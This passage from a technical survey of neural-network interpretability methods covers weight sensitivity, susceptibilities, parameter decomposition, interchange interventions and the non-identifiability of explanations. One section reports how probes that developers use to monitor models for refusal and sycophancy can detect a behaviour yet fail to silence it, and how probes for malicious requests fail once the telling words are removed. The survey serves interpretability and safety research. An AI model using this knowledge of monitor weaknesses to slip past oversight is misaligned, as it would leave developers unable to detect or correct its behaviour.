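The experiments test whether the weight directions have the predicted effect on the function, and they do near the current weights. The scores for individual weights remain untested because there was no independent record of which weights encode the symmetry. A high score means that adjusting that weight is an efficient way to alter the symmetry, starting from the current weights, but the network need not store the symmetry there.

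### Susceptibilities

Singular learning theory suggests a different measurement. Instead of taking one step from the trained weights, we consider a whole distribution of nearby weights that perform almost as well. In Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, the distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term makes weights with low loss more likely, and the second keeps them near the trained weights w*. The numbers n, β and γ set the strength of each term. The distribution is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep.

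Now shift the data slightly, for example by adding more computer code to a general mix of text. The loss changes, so the distribution of near-optimal weights changes too. A susceptibility measures how fast some chosen quantity φ, averaged over that distribution, responds to the shift. If h is the share of new data, then

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The covariance on the right uses only the original distribution, so nobody has to retrain the network on the shifted data.

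A two-weight example shows what this measures. Half the data are of type A, with loss a², and half are of type B, with loss b², where a and b are the distances of two weights from their trained values. The overall loss is ½a² + ½b². With nβ = 1 and the γ term ignored, a has variance 1 and the average of ½a² is 0.5. Replacing a tenth of the mix with pure type A (h = 0.1) changes the loss to 0.55a² + 0.45b². The average of ½a² falls to about 0.45 and that of ½b² rises to about 0.56, because more A data constrains the weight that handles A more tightly and the weight that handles B less tightly. The susceptibilities are −0.5 and +0.5.

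For a language model, φ is the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights change. Baker and colleagues compute a susceptibility for each head and each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. They subtract each head's average, then interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token and a positive value as a sign that it hinders the prediction.

Baker and colleagues tested this on a transformer with three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Earlier work on the same model had identified five of the heads as an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "v" followed "u" before, the circuit predicts "v" after the next "u". They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and looked for the main patterns in the susceptibilities. In the second pattern, the five induction heads and all the other heads fell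 on opposite sides. This held in four separately trained models.

The agreement is good evidence that the measurement is sensitive to real structure. The measurement does not simply repeat the ablation results, since its per-token values barely correlate with the change in loss after ablating a head. But knowing what to look for helped identify the induction pattern, which accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The first pattern accounts for over 95% in both layers, is nearly uniform across heads, and seems to reflect where words begin and end.

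*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, without starting from a known circuit. It grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters, including exponents in mathematical formulas, sentence openings and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into sparsely used directions. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The responses therefore group tokens in ways that make sense to people and recur across models, but a cluster does not yet identify which computation treats its tokens alike.

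The estimates depend on a sampling procedure that takes noisy steps around the trained weights. Baker and colleagues say the quality of this sampling is their main limitation, because they do not understand well how its settings affect the results. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) adds that the framework does not test whether the response is reproducible. It samples around one set of weights, so it has no independent continuations of training whose spread could provide a baseline for judging differences between checkpoints.

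### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition comes closest to describing the mechanism as a list of parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose writing a network's weights as a sum of components, each a vector in weight space. Any one input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible.

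Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They hold that a single component, a direction in weight space, implements this knowledge, even if it involves neurons in several layers. Moving the weights along this direction changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, but deleting the component has no effect on any other input. This applies the flat-direction idea to each input separately and makes it stricter. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) points out that the output must stay the same even when an unused component is removed entirely, while a flat direction only requires this for small steps.

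Braun and colleagues started with a toy network that compresses 40 inputs, few of them active at once, into 10 hidden numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Each input uses its own column of the weight matrix, so the columns are natural candidates for the true mechanisms. The recovered components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 94% as long. In a smaller network with five inputs and two hidden numbers, the similarity was 0.998 and the length 89%.

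This first method estimated each component's importance from gradients and needed the number of active components in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaces the estimate with actual ablations. A small auxiliary network assigns each component c an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on input x. Each component is then multiplied by a random number between g_c(x) and 1, and the decomposition is trained to keep the output the same. This means a component can shrink by any amount if its importance is 0 but must stay whole if its importance is 1. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0, so a component keeps a high value only if shrinking it changes the output. On the same toy networks, the similarity rose to 1.000 and the lengths came within about 1% of their true values.

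A harder toy network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The older method split its output matrix into 100 components, one per function, while the newer one produced a single block that every function uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think the block is correct and the older result came from a poor choice of the number of active components, but they say they were originally unsure which answer was right. The "ground truth" for this matrix therefore depends partly on the newer decomposition, so the matrix is a weaker test than the columns in the first toy network.

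The criteria can also fail to single out one split. In the sign network from the first section, the weights a1, a2 and k form the vector (1, 1, 3). We can split it into (1, 0, 0), which is needed on both test inputs, and (0, 1, 3), which we can partly or fully delete. We can also split it into (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Both splits add up to the original weights, use one component per input and consist of equally simple parts, but the first attributes the computation to a1 and the second to a2.

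### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved version to a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 had any role. The model needs about 205 of them at each position in a text.

The main improvement is a search for the most damaging ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to be preserved under every combination of full and partial ablations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, because removing them all together is too weak a test. They show this with a deliberately absurd decomposition that has a separate component for every training example, tuned to give the right output on that example alone, and one more component that makes the total equal the original weights. If we keep only the component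 for the current example, the output is perfect, even though the decomposition is just a lookup table. The decomposition fails once we leave some of the other components in place, because they interfere.

The published decomposition falls well short of this. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2. Ablating some combinations of parts that the decomposition labels unimportant therefore changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since a search can exploit tiny random interactions that no realistic edit would trigger, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

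Ordinary ablations do less damage, but they still raise the model's prediction loss from its original 2.71. Randomly ablating the unimportant parts raises it to 2.84, and keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises it to 2.94. The model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the parts left out account for much of what it learned later.

### Mattering and carrying

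Together, these methods can support claims of the form "changing these weights in this way, by this much, alters the output on these inputs but not on those". The decomposition studies can support the strongest such claims because they specify the inputs and test large changes. The familiar objection is that a weight can affect the output without carrying anything, like g in the sign network.

Part of the reply is that weights implement the computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues stress. Someone who wants to know how the network gets from input to output needs to know about g, because scaling the result is one of the steps. If that is the goal, the objection doesn't apply. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that sensitivity alone identifies which internal coordinate carries the answer.

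A decomposition also records where each component matters. Given "< u , v", the 67-million-parameter model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Deleting one subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, deleting another lowers it to 0.243, and deleting both lowers it to 0.046. The probability moves to other closing symbols, so beyond showing that the model needs these subcomponents, the deletions suggest that they help select the angle bracket in particular.

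Yet in the same example, deleting one output subcomponent of the last attention layer almost destroys the prediction, even though Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent probably just keeps the activity at its usual size. They based this on its strong links to many later parts, since the ablation alone made it look at least as important as the others. The pattern across inputs does not always help either. In the sign network, both g and the pair a1 and a2 are needed on every test input.

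Proponents can also check their findings against the network's hidden activity. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. They used susceptibilities to identify some compass directions between mouse and cheese as special to the network. When they changed the hidden activity to steer the mouse away from a direction, this was harder on average for the directions they had identified. This agreement makes it less likely that the susceptibilities are an artefact of sampling, but the steering does not identify a coordinate whose value determines where the mouse goes.

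Decomposing the weights identifies candidate coordinates more directly. Each subcomponent in the language model has the form uvᵀ, so it projects the activity onto v and adds u, scaled by that projection, to the output. The projection is a candidate internal coordinate, and we can test what it responds to by changing u. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and replaced its u with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

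They chose this example because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Still, the edit provides a kind of evidence that deletion cannot. The projection onto v must differ between emoticons and most other text, or the edit would have put an "o" everywhere. But the edit doesn't show whether the original model used this projection to complete emoticons, since at least five other subcomponents in the same matrix also respond to them.

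## The view that only setting a coordinate's value identifies it

Interventionists hold that a coordinate carries the answer only if setting it to a different value changes the output in the predicted way. The emoticon edit did not meet this standard because it changed what the model outputs when the projection onto v is large, but did not set the projection itself to a new value.

### What counts as an intervention

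The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both hold that X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. The example of a barometer shows why the intervention has to be suitable. Low air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts storms, but moving the needle by hand does not bring one.

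The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward wrote, gives four conditions for an intervention on X that tests for an effect on Y:

- It alone determines X, so X's usual causes no longer influence it.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It has no cause of its own that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

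A drug trial without a placebo breaks the rule against bypassing X, because patients may recover just from expecting the drug to work. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's needle breaks the rule about the intervention's own causes, so the reading will still predict storms.

Code can overwrite any value in a neural network, so taking full control of X is easy. Setting X without also changing the output's other causes is harder, because a single direction in activation space can carry several pieces of information.

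In Pearl's account, each variable has its own equation that determines it from its direct causes. To intervene on X, we replace X's equation with X = x and leave all the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish setting X from observing it.

Two systems can agree on every observation but respond differently to an intervention. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a network has an input x and an internal coordinate m = 2x. Its output could be y = x + 3m or y = 7x. Both formulas give 7x on every input, so m predicts the output perfectly either way. But if m is set to 0 while x is 1, a network that uses m outputs 1, while one that doesn't still outputs 7. A probe only observes m, so it cannot distinguish these networks.

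The requirement that *some* intervention on X changes Y is easy to meet. In the sign network, swapping h1's value showed that it is a cause of the output. Deleting a1 did not show this because deletion tests only the value zero. But z is also a cause by this standard, since setting it to 1 can flip the output. z is always 0 on the test inputs, so it can't carry information about x.

Woodward's criterion therefore picks out everything that could influence the output. To find what carries the answer on a given set of inputs, we also have to limit the new values to ones the coordinate takes on those inputs. Interchange interventions do this by taking the new value from another run.

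Identifying the role of a component that has a backup requires a combination of interventions. The encyclopedia describes a gene complex that becomes active only when another one fails. Disabling the main complex leaves the organism's trait unchanged because the backup takes over. A geneticist can reveal the main complex's role by holding the backup inactive and then varying the main complex.

### Changing a law and setting a value

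Editing a weight changes one of the network's computations for every input. Setting a coordinate's value overrides only the computation of that coordinate, and only in one run. The rest of the network still computes as usual, so we can see what effect the new value has.

A small network shows why a weight edit can do damage without revealing which variable carried the information:

p = x
q = 1
y = (w1·p)·(w2·q)

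The input x is −1 or +1, and both weights are 1, so the output equals x. Only p carries information about the input. The variable q acts as a gate that is always open.

| Experiment | y when x = +1 | y when x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | −1 |
| set w1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| set w2 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| give p its value from the other input | −1 | +1 |
| give q its value from the other input | +1 | −1 |

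Deleting either weight destroys the function in the same way. Smaller edits also fail to distinguish p from q, because multiplying either w1 or w2 by any number c gives an output of cx. Measuring sensitivity to these two weights will therefore give identical results for p and q, however careful the measurement, whereas a single swap distinguishes them.

Other edits to the network's laws can tell them apart. Changing p's law to p = x + 0.5 gives outputs of 1.5 and −0.5, while changing q's law to q = 1.5 gives 1.5 and −1.5. These edits work because they directly shift the values of p and q, much as an intervention would. The interventionist therefore argues that we need to vary the coordinate's value and see what follows. Weight edits are usually a clumsy way to do this because they act on every input and often on many coordinates at once.

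In Dräger's copying network, deleting the couplings T_C→R changes the law that updates the activity at every time step, so it disturbs many patterns of activity before the network begins to reproduce the sequence. Suppose we want to know whether a particular group of patterns stores the third symbol. The deletion can affect the output through other patterns, which violates Woodward's rule against bypassing X. A more direct test would be to wait until the input ends, set those patterns to the values they had in a run with a different third symbol, and check whether the network now reproduces that symbol and leaves the other seven unchanged.

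### Predicting the result of a swap

A swap is most informative when researchers predict its result in advance. To do this, they write their hypothesis as a simple algorithm with named variables. They then work out the counterfactual label, which is what the algorithm would output if one variable took its value from the donor's run.

For example, a language model might answer "What is two months after April?" by combining a starting month with a number of months. If the donor prompt asks for six months after October and we transfer only its starting month, the algorithm computes two months after October, so the counterfactual label is December. The receiver's own answer is June and the donor's is April, so an output of December is hard to explain unless the swap changed the starting month and left the number of months alone.

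We also need to know where the variable is. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network that swapping individual neurons can give the wrong impression. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two neurons are rotated mixtures of the inputs:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
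h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The output is "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

Let the receiver's input be (0, 1) and the donor's (1, 1). If we transfer the first input's value, the receiver should behave as if its input were (1, 1) and output "true". Swapping h1 gives the activity (0.60, 0.94), whose sum of 1.54 is too small, so the output stays "false". This result does not show that the network fails to represent its inputs separately.

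The network does represent x1 and x2, but along directions that combine both neurons. The projection 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals x1, and −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2 equals x2. If we swap the value of the x1 projection and convert back to neurons, the activity becomes (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, and the output changes to "true" as predicted.

### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows the right directions beforehand. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which finds them by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Each round of the search goes as follows:

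1. Run the network on the receiver's input and on the donor's, and record the hidden activity h_r and h_d at a chosen place.
2. Rotate both activity vectors, so that the candidate directions become coordinate axes.
3. Replace the receiver's values on k of these axes with the donor's.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish the receiver's run.
5. Compare the output with the counterfactual label, and adjust the rotation to make that label more likely.

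Rotating, replacing and rotating back have the combined effect

ĥ = h_r + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_r).

The k columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. Multiplying by Rᵀ reads k coordinates from the activity, and multiplying by R writes the difference between the donor's and receiver's coordinates back into it. Activity perpendicular to these vectors doesn't change.

The search minimises the training loss

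−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | xᵢ, ĥᵢ),

where cᵢ is the counterfactual label for swap i, and p is the probability that the network assigns to it after the swap. The loss is small when the network gives the predicted answers with confidence.

Researchers then report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the counterfactual label. Ideally, they measure it on swaps that were not used in the search. An accuracy of 100% means that the coordinates behave just as the algorithm's variable would on the tested swaps.

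Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the results. In the network's first layer, the search found directions for these two intermediate results with an accuracy of 1.00. Groups of individual neurons matched the results less accurately, reaching 0.60 when chosen by brute-force search and 0.73 when chosen for being closest to the learned directions. A rival hypothesis, that the layer just stores the first object's identity, scored about 0.5, which is chance. These figures are the best of three searches, measured on the same swaps used in the searches, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

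The same researchers found a case in a language model where perfect accuracy was misleading. They trained the model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. Swapping a variable for whether one word implies the other gave an accuracy of 1.00. But they could also isolate the identity of one of the words within the same directions, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The model was storing the two words at that point and had not yet computed the relation between them. Testing only the original hypothesis would have wrongly suggested that it had.

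The search can also succeed too easily. Geiger and colleagues raised its accuracy even in an untrained network with a very large hidden layer, and later work has examined how extensive this problem is.

### How a language model adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find out how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that the model's activity represents the months in a circle, which suggested that the model might answer by moving six places around it.

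The search located the calculation in a block of neurons in the 18th layer. Just before this block, swapping the starting month or the number of months gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. The block therefore takes in the two quantities and produces something that determines the answer.

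This leaves open whether the block moves around a circle of months or adds ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so ordinary addition gives 6 + 8 = 14, which the model would then have to convert to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by taking the relevant coordinates from the August question and putting them into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to output 14.

Across many such swaps, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, if we count answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. A model moving around a circle of twelve would have given the same number for both.

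Swaps in the other direction also worked. For example, the coordinates from "6+8=" made the model answer a months question with "February". The model converted sums correctly at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it did about as well as when it answers normally. When the model got a question wrong, such as twenty months after October, moving its activity into an addition prompt often revealed the correct sum, in this case 30. The mistake seems to occur when the model converts the sum into a month.

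Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, that write to the coordinates found by the search. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the block's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The deletions show that the 28 neurons matter a great deal, but these results are consistent with either a circle or a sum, and the researchers needed swaps between tasks to tell the two apart.

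The result is good evidence for a shared addition step in this model. It covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how the model turns the sum into a month.

### What a failed swap can show

Searches of this kind don't always succeed. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carries in column addition, such as the 1 that moves to the next column in 27 + 15. Probes predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71% accuracy at an early stage of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's final training and 74% at a late stage. Always guessing the more common case gave 57%.

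Dalton then tried to change the carry in problems chosen so that a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Intervening on the directions found by distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 test pairs at the early stage and 8 of 64 at the late one. Replacing whole stretches of activity never produced it. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions.

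So the probe's direction does not control the carry at the places Dalton tested, but this doesn't show that the model ignores carries. The information could be spread over several layers or positions in the text, or take a form that no flat set of directions captures. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place, or the search may have missed a good set of directions. Or the model may not add column by column, in which case there is no carry to find. Because a failed swap leaves all these explanations open, it is much weaker evidence than a successful one.

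### Matching the claim to the evidence

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activity in a layer predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
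| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Changing it here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful request. Would a certain change in activity have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other requests |

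Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. Some of these mismatches may only reflect how the field uses words, because Joshi and colleagues had to decide how strong a claim verbs such as "encodes" make.

Deleting a weight is an intervention, so a perturbation asymmetry is more than an association. It is limited as evidence about a coordinate because the experimenter intervened on weights rather than on the coordinate itself. A study can therefore provide interventional evidence, but for a different claim from the one in its conclusion. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the exact quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow, and the explanations that their evidence cannot distinguish.

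Rerunning the same prompt with one change helps answer counterfactual questions about a neural network, but we still have to decide what else to hold fixed. For example, if we remove a part and a backup takes over, the answer depends on whether we let the backup respond. Joshi and colleagues leave open when a rerun with swapped activity is enough to answer a counterfactual question.

They also warn against treating control as proof of representation. If pushing a model's activity along a direction makes it refuse more often, that direction can be used to control refusal, but it may still mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

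### Safety probes that detect and steer but fail to silence

The difference matters in practice because developers use probes to monitor language models for unwanted behaviour. In 2026 an independent researcher compared three uses of a probe's direction in activation space. Developers can use the direction to *detect* a behaviour from the model's activity. They can also use it to *steer* the model, if pushing the activity along the direction changes how often the behaviour occurs, and to *silence* the behaviour, if removing the activity's component along the direction makes the behaviour less common.

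The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in four model families. The researcher found each direction either by taking the difference between the average activity with and without the behaviour or by fitting a logistic regression classifier. Every direction could steer the model, and stronger pushes had larger effects, but silencing a direction was much less reliable.

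| Model and behaviour | Difference of averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | silenced | silenced |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | silenced | no effect |
| Gemma-2, refusal | refusals rose by 3 points | silenced |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | failed | failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The write-up gives a detection score (AUROC) of at least 0.91 for every direction, but the results list 0.49 for the difference of averages in Mistral. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of the behaviour above a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Mistral direction therefore failed to detect the behaviour as well as to silence it. The clearest examples of directions that detect the behaviour well but cannot silence it are the difference of averages in Gemma-2 and logistic regression for sycophancy in Llama-3.

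A probable explanation is that some directions mostly track a feature that accompanies the behaviour, such as the prompt's formality or length. Removing such a direction leaves the real cause in place. When the researcher corrected the Gemma-2 direction for other variation among the prompts, removing it lowered refusals by 17 percentage points instead of raising them by 3.

Other work supports the idea that probes can rely on such cues. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports on probes that detected malicious requests with a perfect score of 1.0. After the most telling words were removed, the score fell below 0.10, which means the probes ranked most examples the wrong way round.

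The researcher also proposed a rule for choosing between the original and the corrected direction. In 17 of 22 cases, the rule selected a direction that silenced the behaviour, and in the other five it correctly indicated that none would work. But the researcher chose the rule's threshold using the same data, so the rule still needs to be tested on new models and behaviours. The experiments also considered only single directions, and later parts of a model may rebuild a signal after it is removed.

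Silencing is a form of ablation and has the same weaknesses, so the researcher goes too far in regarding it as the only one of the three tests that proves a direction has a causal role. It can miss a direction that has a backup, as with h1 in the sign network. It could also pick out a direction that the model needs for any sensible answer, like the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, rather than one specific to the behaviour.

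An interchange intervention would avoid both problems if it transferred only that coordinate and the output changed as predicted. The coordinate's value is natural because it comes from a real run, but combining it with the rest of the receiver's activity may produce an unnatural state. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports this for several common methods.

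## The view that the evidence leaves several mechanisms standing, and the reply that control is enough

A swap that changes the output exactly as predicted is better evidence than a deletion that harms performance, but a rival hypothesis may predict the same output. Sceptics think this is usually the case, and that even a perfect score on interchange tests often leaves several incompatible mechanisms possible.

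### Identifiability, from statistics to explanations

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Enough data will then single out the true setting. The economist Thomas Rothenberg set out general conditions for this in 1971. If p(y; θ) is the probability of data y under parameters θ, the model is identifiable when

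p(y; θ₁) = p(y; θ₂) for every y implies θ₁ = θ₂.

The model y = (a + b)x, plus some noise, fails this test. If the data show that a + b is 3, then a = 1 and b = 2 fit, but so do a = 10 and b = −7, and the equivalence class contains every pair with that sum. More measurements of the same kind estimate the sum more precisely but never separate a from b. To narrow the class, we need either an extra assumption, such as b = 1, or a different experiment, such as switching off a and measuring what remains.

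Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of neural networks. For a given behaviour and a given set of standards, they call the explanation identifiable if exactly one candidate meets the standards. Two explanations conflict if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

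A coarse description and a detailed description of the same mechanism don't conflict in this sense. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal model that simplifies a circuit consistently. By that definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on finding conflicting explanations at the same level of detail.

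### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried the two strategies interpretability researchers commonly use.

The first strategy, "where-then-what", starts by looking for a circuit. Méloux and colleagues checked whether each possible subnetwork still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. For each one that did, they worked through its neurons layer by layer and listed the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that each neuron could be computing given the neurons that feed into it.

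The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues wrote XOR as a combination of simpler gates, then searched all groups of neurons for places where those gates might be. A placement counted as perfect if every interchange intervention changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

| Strategy | Finding in the XOR network | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where-then-what | circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
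| Where-then-what | average interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Where-then-what | interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| What-then-where | perfect placements of two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect placements, so the interchange test could not distinguish between them or locate either one. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They also tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four passed, each in at least two places.

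The second network shows where some of this multiplicity comes from. In one of its circuits, a first-layer neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. If we count the neuron as "on" above 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. If we put the threshold at −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. A second neuron in the same layer behaves the same way, so the two can exchange roles, and the circuit has 24 interpretations.

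A critic could fairly object that this neuron's activity just falls as the number of 1s in the input rises, and that the ambiguity appears only because each neuron must have a two-valued label. Two of the four successful formulas are also suspiciously similar, since "not both, and at least one" uses the same neurons as "neither both nor none" with the on and off labels swapped. But this objection does not remove all the conflicts, because the other two formulas add a step in the second layer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which builds on this work, also tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

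When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

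Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope that large models, which have to do many things with the same neurons, would also have fewer explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large language model, so we don't know how many explanations it would find.

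### A map that fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activity to find the coordinates it will swap. A rotation is only one kind of invertible map, and a network might store its variables in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow every invertible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test perfectly on any network, given five assumptions:

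- We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with texts or digital images.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so it loses no information about them.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works much like a lookup table. In the XOR example, we can number the inputs 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). Since each input gives a different hidden state, we can relabel those states with two new coordinates, u and w, which both equal the input's number. Ordinary runs then produce only the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4).

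Suppose we claim that u stores the first input. Swapping u from input 4 into a run on input 1 gives the pair (4, 1), which no input produces. The map has to turn this pair back into a hidden state, but we can choose any state the network doesn't already use. Our claim predicts an output of 1, because the first input is now 1 and the second is still 0, so we choose a state that makes the network output 1.

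Now suppose we claim instead that u stores the final answer. The same swap should then give 0, the answer for input 4, so we send (4, 1) to a state that makes the network output 0. Each claim passes every test with its own map because we filled in the right answers for off-distribution states by hand, so passing doesn't show which claim is true of the network. Sutter and colleagues extend this construction layer by layer to algorithms with many variables.

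Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that ordinary training can find such maps, at least for some algorithms. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, two people such as Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

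These random models fall outside the theorem because they don't solve the task. The most likely explanation is that the map had learned the task itself. The search trains the map to produce the algorithm's answers after a swap, and a powerful enough map can do this using whatever information about the input the random network preserves.

Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, while one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

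This suggests that training arranges the information so that a simple map can recover it, and that a simple map's success is evidence about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have contributed part of the solution.

### Restricting the maps

Allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, would block the lookup table, but it assumes that networks store their variables in straight directions in activation space, and some don't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences, a task much like Dräger's copy task. In those networks, a vector's direction encoded which symbol it stood for, and its size encoded the symbol's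 position. A search limited to rotations could miss this mechanism.

Simple maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Yet a swap can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

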